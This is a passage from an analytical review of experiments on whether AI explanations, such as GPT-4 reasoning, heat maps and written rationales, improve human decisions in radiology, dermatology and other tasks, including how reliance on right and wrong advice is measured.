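| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% | 94.0% |

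Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so advice with one more correct diagnosis in 20 could raise a group's accuracy by up to 4.5 points if hardly anyone would have solved that case otherwise. That is more than half of the 7.2 points.

When GPT-4's diagnosis and the accompanying explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the reasons followed the advice 30.4% of the time, against 30.6% in the prediction-only group. This counts against Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasons helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong, because those who saw them should then have followed wrong advice less often. The prediction-only group also received some wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and followed those 25.0% of the time. These rates are rough because they come from only four or five cases per format. The results for correct diagnoses also count against the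 idea that radiologists were checking the reasoning. They followed these diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step reasons were correct and 94.0% of the time when the reasons contained errors.

The radiologists who saw lists followed wrong advice far more often than those who saw step-by-step reasons, but the two formats differ in more than their reasoning. The researchers point out that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

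The last column of the table gives the fairest comparison. Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats had the right diagnosis and explanation, or all three had the wrong ones. On these cases, step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant advantage over the single diagnosis, and the list did slightly better than either. But this test could miss a real difference between the formats, because accuracy was near 90% or above in every group with AI, which left little room for an explanation to help. The researchers also note that their selection removed cases on which AI advice made a larger difference.

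They also ran a regression on all the cases that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). This is the best evidence in the paper that the reasons themselves helped. It isn't decisive, because GPT-4 got different cases right in each format, and those cases may have differed in difficulty, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Other adjustments weakened the result. Adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills left a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval that included zero (−0.9 to 14.9). Adjusting for decision time and the length of the advice and answers reduced the difference to 2.5 points. This last figure is hard to interpret because the format largely determined the length. The step-by-step advice averaged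 189 words, three times as many as the single diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues reply that they deliberately let the accuracy of the advice vary to mirror real use, since a hospital that changes its prompt will change the diagnoses along with the explanations. This is a good answer for a hospital choosing between these three prompts, and 7.2 points is the right figure for that choice, but it can't support a general claim about explanations. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital where several of the researchers work, credits the gain to the explanations in its press release. GPT-4 alone also outperformed all four groups, so a format could have raised accuracy just by making radiologists defer to GPT-4 more.

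The researchers could have separated the two effects by using the step-by-step prompt for everyone and deleting the reasons from what the prediction-only group saw. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) solved the problem another way in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course and whether people earned more than a certain amount, using prompts that asked for neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. Then they kept only the cases where all three prompts produced the same prediction. The explanations were also similar in length.

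Their 320 participants were about equally accurate whether they saw one of these explanations or the prediction alone. They followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, whether it was right or wrong, much as lay people did in the dermatology experiments described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The participants were online workers judging strangers from a table of facts, so we can't infer from this result what radiologists would do. The study does show that researchers can keep the advice the same while using a language model to vary the explanation.

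### Meaningless explanations

Groups that receive identical advice still differ in other ways. People who see an explanation have more to read, spend longer on each case and may think the product more sophisticated. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues has a related weakness, because people with explanations had to wait longer than the prediction-only group. The explanations appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only at the end.

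Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. The equivalent here is a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but conveys nothing new. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 94% agreed if the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

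Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked thirty people to use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic explanations, which give no real information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten were told how the app supposedly used the mother's details to calculate calories and nutrients, and how certain the results were. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations.

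For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people did in each of the groups given real and placebic explanations. With groups this small, chance could account for the difference. But without the placebic group, researchers would have credited the content of the real explanations, perhaps wrongly. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend using placebic explanations as a baseline.

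Lai and Tan's random heat maps served the same purpose. People followed the model's verdict 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones, and both rates were higher than with the verdict alone. Only the gap between the two can come from which words were highlighted. Participants also followed the model more often when told it was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy. This effect disappeared when the message added that 50% meant 5 correct answers out of 10. Experimenters should therefore give every group the same statement about the model's accuracy.

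A placebic explanation is not always a neutral baseline. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start drawing a US state pension. After each practice answer, one group saw only the correct age. A second group also read a placebic message, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". A third group read a useful message, for example that people with long lifespans should file later to get larger monthly payments. In a test without help, the average error was 2.87 years for the group with no explanations, 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.52 for the group with useful explanations.

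The useful explanations were significantly better than the placebic ones (p = 0.0025) but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.07), although they beat both on a second measure, the bonus participants earned. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, an earlier experiment with chess puzzles by the same team, also found a significant advantage only over placebic explanations. In both experiments, using only the placebic baseline would have made the useful explanations look more clearly successful. Placebic explanations may waste people's attention, which would make real explanations look better by comparison.

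People can also react against a bad explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. The safest design includes both a prediction-only group, to test whether adding the explanation is worthwhile, and a placebic group, to test whether the explanation's content is responsible for any effect.

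### Who answers first

Researchers must also decide whether people see the AI's advice before or after forming their own opinion. People tend to stay close to the first answer they encounter, an effect called anchoring. A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may not look for others, and one who has already settled on a diagnosis may dismiss good advice.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. The 70 US doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the AI, read its response and decided whether to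 revise. In both groups, the AI could also summarise where it and the doctor disagreed and critique each diagnosis.

Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference of 3.0 points could easily be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%.

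The order also affected the AI. It had instructions to analyse each case independently, even after seeing the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. An AI that repeats a doctor's ideas is less useful as a second opinion. The two groups also received different advice, the same problem as in the radiology experiment. Researchers who want to study only the effect of order on people can generate the advice beforehand and show everyone the same text. Chu and colleagues did this in their age-guessing experiment, where one group guessed before seeing the network's prediction and then guessed again. That group's average error was 8.5 years, almost the same as the 8.4 for people who saw the prediction straight away.

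Everett and colleagues' trial provides little evidence about explanations, because no group saw the AI's diagnoses without its commentary. The researchers credit their collaborative design for the doctors' improvement, citing an earlier trial with the same cases in which doctors using ordinary GPT-4 did not improve significantly. But the two trials involved different doctors at different times, and 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in the later one. A third group using ordinary GPT-4 in the later trial would have allowed a comparison between randomly assigned doctors.

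### The same people or different people

The no-AI score in that trial was 75%, taken from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI second. These doctors' final answers were compared with their own first answers, which is a within-person comparison. The doctors who saw the AI first had to be compared with the other group's first answers, which is a between-person comparison. Within-person comparisons are more precise because differences in skill cancel out. The estimated gain was 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) for the doctors who revised their own answers and 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) for those who saw the AI first, with an interval almost twice as wide.

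The disadvantage of comparing people with themselves is that they change as they go along. The doctors who revised their answers had a second look at every case, and some would have spotted a mistake without any AI. Both melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues have this weakness. One remedy is a control group that looks again without new information. Another is a crossover design, in which everyone does half of the cases with explanations and half without, and the researchers vary which cases come with explanations. Nobody sees a case twice, and practice and tiredness affect both conditions about equally if the order of the conditions varies too. People may still carry habits from one half to the other, for instance by continuing to look for a feature that the explanations pointed out.

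Between-person designs avoid these problems but need more participants, because chance can put the better doctors in one group. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that differences in skill between their groups of 23 to 30 radiologists could have contributed to their result.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a within-person design that reveals the AI's help in stages. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to pick. The students first answered alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heat map or a few lines of text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025.

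| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the prediction made the students more accurate. Adding the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Differences in skill or in the quality of the advice can't explain this, because each comparison uses the same student, the same puzzle and the same AI answer. But by the third stage the students had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. Most real systems show the prediction and the explanation together, which might work better or worse. With 27 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the explanation.

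Cohen and colleagues followed this with a between-person experiment on 100 students, in which each person with AI saw all of its help at once. To equalise the advice, they chose ten puzzles for each AI group so that the AI was right on exactly six. Because two AI models supplied the answers, different groups got different puzzles, which may have varied in difficulty. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The groups with AI were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, with no significant differences among those that saw the prediction alone or with text, a heat map or probabilities.

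In a third experiment, 80 students answered ten law school admission questions, like those that Bansal and colleagues used, with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six. This time the explanation made a large difference. Students who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw its short comments on each option. The size of the effect is uncertain with 20 students per group, but differences in the accuracy of the advice can't account for it. Always accepting the AI's answer can't account for it either, since a student who did that would have scored 60%.

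## Measuring decisions when the advice is right and when it is wrong

An explanation can change many decisions without changing average accuracy. If it persuades people to follow an AI more often, whatever the AI recommends, they will get more cases right when the AI is right and fewer when it is wrong, and the two changes can cancel out. Something like this happened in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Researchers can see this only if they score the two kinds of cases separately.

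### Counting what people do with advice

In a hypothetical example, a doctor looks at photographs of 100 lesions and decides whether each is a melanoma or a harmless mole. The doctor then sees an AI's answer for each one and decides again.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Doctor's final answer | Lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 |
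| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

The doctor was right on 62 lesions at first and on 77 after seeing the advice. The AI was right on 80.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice. The doctor ended up with the AI's answer on 11 of the 20 lesions that the AI got wrong, which is 55%. On eight of those 11, though, the doctor had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) counts only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first, which makes over-reliance 3 out of 12, or 25%. Under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice, is 12 out of 80 (15%) if all the AI's right answers count, and 12 out of 30 (40%) if only disagreements do. The same behaviour can therefore produce very different rates, and rates from two papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

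*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes another common pair. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct when the advice is right, here 18 out of 30, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that they keep when the advice is wrong, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. Researchers need both numbers because a doctor can score 100% on either one without judging when to listen to the AI. A doctor who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a doctor who always ignored it would get the opposite scores.

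An explanation can improve one of these numbers and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people who saw example cases had a relative AI reliance 0.3% to 32.9% higher than people who saw feature-based explanations. But their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation.

Both measures require a first answer, so they don't work for people who see the advice from the start. For those people, researchers can compare accuracy between groups separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

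When the answer is a number, many researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a doctor first puts the risk of melanoma at 40%, the AI estimates 80% and the doctor then settles on 60%, the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and unstable when the two are close. If the AI had estimated 42% and the doctor had moved to 45%, the weight would be 2.5.

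A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't include the correct answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an earlier argument that the weight of advice can't show whether people distinguish good advice from bad. A doctor who moves halfway towards every AI estimate has a weight of 0.5 whether the estimates are good or bad. Researchers can partly fix this by calculating the weight separately for accurate and inaccurate advice.

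### Skin diagnoses by lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments, run in 2024, that separated right from wrong advice. According to Columbia DBMI, *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs from a pool divided equally between melanomas and moles, and between light and dark skin. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly ten and wrong on two, which is close to its real accuracy. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of assistance:

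- the prediction and the AI's confidence in it, with no further explanation
- the prediction, its confidence and a heat map
- the prediction, its confidence and three similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- the prediction, its confidence and a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images.

The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and their own network's diagnosis, and asked it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person. The explanation was therefore an argument for the network's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

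People answered each case twice. Half answered alone and then with the AI. The others answered with the AI and then reconsidered after the software hid the AI's output.

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Most of the gain came from recognising harmless moles. The difference in accuracy between light and dark skin also shrank, from 3.3 to 1.7 percentage points, with a network trained to perform similarly on both.

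| Kind of assistance | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The four kinds of assistance come in the same order in every column. The more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if the formats differed mainly in how persuasive they were. The overall differences between formats were not significant. The researchers' statistical model estimated that wrong text did 4.8 points more harm than the prediction alone (0.3 to 9.3), a difference that was only just significant.

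Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. Among low-quality explanations of right predictions, GPT-4V's text raised lay people's accuracy 11.7 points more than heat maps did and 9.2 points more than similar photographs did. This suggests that something other than the text's medical content led people to follow it. When the prediction was wrong, GPT-4V rarely invented a feature and more often applied a real warning sign to an ambiguous picture. For example, it wrote that one half of a harmless but irregular mole did not match the other, which is a standard sign of melanoma.

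In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it.

Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Their average gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with GPT-4V's text (17.7 points). But the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the experiment doesn't show that text is bad for physicians.

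Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy with any format. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the physicians were right on only about one photograph in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis of psoriasis with the AI's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease would have followed bad advice without changing the accuracy score. The share of wrong predictions that physicians adopted would be a better measure.

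To check whether expertise mattered, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if the AI was also right whenever the participant was. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (0.4 to 13.0). Both groups did the same task, so its difficulty can't explain the gap. However, the definition also covers people who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then made a different mistake, so part of the gap may reflect how much the students knew about skin.

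GPT-4V's text also affected people's calibration, meaning how much surer they are when they are right than when they are wrong. When the AI was wrong, the text weakened the link between confidence and accuracy among lay people but strengthened it among physicians, for whom the correlation was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and thought harder about it. The size of this benefit is uncertain because each format was tested with fewer than about 40 physicians.

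The order of advice made no significant difference to accuracy after both rounds. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, but the increase was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians who saw GPT-4V's text, the share rose by 19 points, but the 153 physicians were split into eight groups, so that increase amounts to about four people. Xu recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This precaution takes little effort, but these results alone are not strong evidence for it.

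Xu and colleagues list several limits. Participants saw no medical history and could not examine the patient. Twelve photographs are too few to study individual habits. Lay people normally have to decide whether to see a doctor, not whether a spot is a melanoma. The results may also depend on the particular network and on GPT-4V, which wrote each explanation once. The prompt restricted GPT-4V to listing criteria it was certain of, which may have made it sound confident.

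### How the mix of cases decides the verdict

The overall gains for lay people follow from the mix of ten right predictions and two wrong ones. For GPT-4V's text, the average is

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7 points

and for the prediction alone it is

(10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) / 12 = 4.7 points.

The second figure is slightly below the reported 4.8 because of rounding and statistical adjustment.

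With a different mix, the text could have lost. Compared with the prediction alone, it adds 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI is right and costs 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. If p is the share of cases on which the AI is right, and if these effects stay constant, the two formats are equally good when

4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. Above that, people do better with the text.

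| Right and wrong predictions | Change with text | Change with prediction only |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 1 | +10.5 points | +6.7 points |
| 10 and 2 | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 8 and 4 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| 7 and 5 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| 6 and 6 | −3.9 | −3.0 |

The measured average effect of an explanation depends partly on how many of the predictions shown are right. An experimenter who showed six right and six wrong predictions could have reported that written explanations harm lay people, but with ten right and two wrong, the same behaviour would have been reported as a benefit.

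The table also shows that when people do worse with the text than with the prediction alone, they do worse with either than with no AI. With the text, they begin to do better than unaided when the AI is right about 61% of the time. With the prediction alone, the threshold is about 63%. If the effects are constant and all errors are equally bad, lay people using an AI accurate enough to help them would therefore be at least as accurate on average with the text as with the prediction alone.

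Both conditions are doubtful. If a decision spoiled by wrong advice is weighted twice as heavily as one rescued by right advice, the break-even point between the formats rises from 58% to 73%. The break-even point is also imprecise. The researchers' model gives an interval of 0.3 to 9.3 points for the extra loss, so even if the extra gain stays at 4.8 points, the break-even point could be anywhere from 6% to 66%. Each lay person saw only two wrong predictions, so the estimates of harm come from a fifth as many judgements as the estimates of benefit.

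The effects would change if people noticed a bad model and stopped listening to it, but they may be slow to do so. In one experiment on advice from language models, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance was already 83% on the first trial. It fell to a level not significantly above chance, 21%, only when participants were very confident in their own answer beforehand and got feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. Patients who use a chatbot at home seldom get such feedback.

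Showing participants many wrong predictions gives a more precise estimate of over-reliance, while matching the model's real accuracy gives a more realistic average. Researchers can get both advantages by including plenty of wrong predictions, reporting the effects for right and wrong predictions separately, and then weighting them by how often the model would be right in the clinic. The weighted average is reliable only if people would behave the same way when wrong predictions are rarer.

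### Written explanations from language models

Other recent experiments with language models mostly find the same pattern as Xu and colleagues, with some exceptions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an imaginary model called Theta. Theta was right on half of the questions. Its explanations were paragraphs of supporting facts the researchers obtained from ChatGPT in 2024.

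With an explanation, people's agreement with Theta's right answers rose from 67.2% to 78.2%, and their agreement with its wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly unaided, so Theta's wrong answers often matched people's own guesses.

The gain of 11.0 points was larger than the loss of 4.6, so explanations raised average accuracy even though half of the advice was wrong. By the same calculation as before, they would raise it whenever Theta was right more than about 30% of the time. The break-even point for lay people judging moles was 58%, so neither figure applies to written explanations in general.

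Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could follow but not solve. High-school graduates judged whether an AI's answers to eight questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam were right. Four were. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw one of four kinds of text:

- the model's reasoning trace, the long working that it writes before answering
- a summary of the trace
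- an argument that the answer was right
- arguments both for and against the answer.

The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This measure also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50% when the AI is right half the time and 10% when it is right nine times out of ten. In the study, false trust was 47.3% with the answer alone and lowest, at 40.9%, with arguments on both sides.

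The clearest exception to the usual pattern is an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which students answered law school questions with or without the AI's comments on each option.

| Experiment and format | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| with explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.9% | 46.7% |
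| with argument for the answer | 75.0% | 41.6% |
| with summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% |
| with reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% |
| with arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues, law questions: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| with comments on each option | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The accuracy figures for wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment can be calculated from their totals, since half of the answers were wrong. Their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones is worded more strongly than the results support. Overall accuracy was 60.4% both with those arguments and with the reasoning trace. The trace made people much more likely to accept right answers and only slightly more likely to accept wrong ones. With 25 people per group, the differences in how often people caught wrong answers could easily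 be due to chance.

In the law questions, comments on each option improved students' decisions both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This may be because the comments helped students compare the options, so they could use them to reject the AI's choice as well as to accept it. Even with the comments, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. In the same researchers' experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed right advice 84.2% of the time but recovered from wrong advice only 16.2% of the time. People who saw the AI's probability for each option recovered 37.5% of the time, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The puzzles are patterns, and text about a pattern may be harder to check than text about an argument.

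*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a combined score can mislead. Explanations raised "appropriate reliance", the share of decisions that followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But the AI was right three times out of four, so simply following it more often would raise the score. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the higher score as a sign that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

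Clickable sources seemed to help people catch mistakes. When Kim and colleagues gave three sources in place of an explanation, agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4% and agreement with wrong ones fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. Average accuracy was 52.6% with sources, compared with 47.7% with the explanation and 44.5% with the bare answer. People clicked on a source in only about 28% of cases, so many apparently judged the links by their presence or their names. People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained such a contradiction, so people can't rely on contradictions to spot a model's mistakes.

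Srinivasan and Thomason tried changing the explanation to suit the user. Lay people each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. After every problem, participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was high, doctors who had first disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis accepted it 26% of the time, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected right diagnoses 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise.

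The researchers then showed an argument for the AI's answer only when trust was below 5, and reasons for doubting it only when trust was above 8. These explanations reduced inappropriate reliance at those moments by 9% to 38% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. Always showing supporting arguments brought no similar gains and made the doctors less accurate.

The approach is promising, but these figures may overstate the benefit. Each explanation can change the next trust rating, so the low-trust moments in one group may involve different people and problems from those in another. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors in each. In the science questions, a forced ten-second pause without an explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so some of the benefit of an explanation may come from making people pause.

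### Beating both the person and the AI

Better discernment should eventually lead to complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The invented doctor's final score of 77 was well above the doctor's own 62 but below the AI's 80, so always accepting the AI's answer would have been better. Complementary performance was possible, because the doctor's own answer was right in 12 of the 20 cases the AI got wrong. If the doctor had kept those 12 answers and accepted all of the AI's right ones, the final score would have been 92.

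Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments to make complementary performance possible. They matched the AI's accuracy to people's. For the reviews, they also paid an extra bonus only to participants who scored above 90%, which nobody could reach by blindly following the AI. In total, 1,626 people took part.

Even without explanations, people and the AI did better together than either did alone on all three tasks. On the book reviews, highlighting the evidence for the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, the opposite of what happened on the other tasks. Most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were on ones that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes made people less willing to defer to the AI.

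They also tried an adaptive format, which highlighted evidence for the AI's answer when it was confident and for both answers when it was unsure. As intended, people agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, but overall accuracy still did not improve. Doubting a recommendation helps only people who can find the right answer themselves, and the AI was sometimes confident when it was wrong.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how many individuals beat the AI. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 30.0% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, as were 31.2% of those who also saw a neutral explanation. The shares were 22.5% with a persuasive explanation and 23.8% with an extremely persuasive one, but these differences were not significant.

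Researchers can't establish complementary performance without all the comparison groups. The students who read comments on the law questions were more accurate than the AI, but Cohen and colleagues had no group that answered alone, so some of the students might have done as well without help.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of earlier experiments, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, which puts different tasks on one scale. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) higher than people alone but 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39) lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone, so complementary performance was not the norm.

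When people alone did better than the AI alone, the pair beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface for classifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, and the AI was right 73% of the time at each. People alone were right 81% of the time about the birds, and the pair reached 90%. For the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

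AI explanations made no significant difference to how much people with AI outperformed people alone, or to how they compared with the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on the choice of task and how people and AI divide the work. The finding doesn't support going that far, because they compared average performance across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Their analysis could therefore miss an effect that a comparison with a group shown only the AI's predictions would reveal. And if explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, we would expect a small average effect. They also acknowledge that the effect of explanations might depend on the type of AI, and that they had too few studies to check.

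Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Unlike in the earlier study, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

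The researchers treat this association as exploratory. They tested each characteristic separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The agents may also have misread some papers, though a second AI found no wrong averages or sample sizes in a sample of 30. Even if the association is real, it doesn't mean explanations help people recognise errors. The gain over people alone was also larger when the AI outperformed them, and in that case people can raise their scores just by deferring to it more often, as with the fake hotel reviews.

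## Measuring whether people understand the model

People can make better decisions by following an accurate AI more closely, without learning anything about how it works. So to find out whether an explanation helps people understand a model, researchers have to ask them about the model itself. They mostly use four kinds of test, and each can mislead differently.

### Four tests of understanding

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two ways of testing simulatability. In one, forward simulation, a person sees a case and predicts the model's output. A dermatologist might look at a new photograph and say whether the model will call the spot a melanoma. The dermatologist can do well by diagnosing the spot without considering the model, because an accurate model will usually reach the same answer.

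In counterfactual simulation, a person sees a case, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of the case. For example, they might predict whether the model would still output "melanoma" if someone wiped the ink off the skin. This tests whether people know what the output depends on, but only for the changes the researchers thought of. Someone who has learned how the ink affects the output may know nothing about how the model uses borders or colours.

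Researchers can also check whether people notice when the model is wrong. But a dermatologist may catch a mistake using only their knowledge of skin, and someone who understands the model well may miss one because they haven't noticed what is unusual about the case.

Finally, researchers can ask people which features the model uses. The answers can show that someone has a wrong theory of the model that happens to give correct predictions. But some people can't put into words what they have learned. To score the answers, researchers also need to know which features the model actually uses, and with a neural network they rarely do.

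### The simulatability gain

People can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation, so researchers measure the difference that the explanation makes:

simulatability gain = prediction accuracy with explanations − prediction accuracy without explanations

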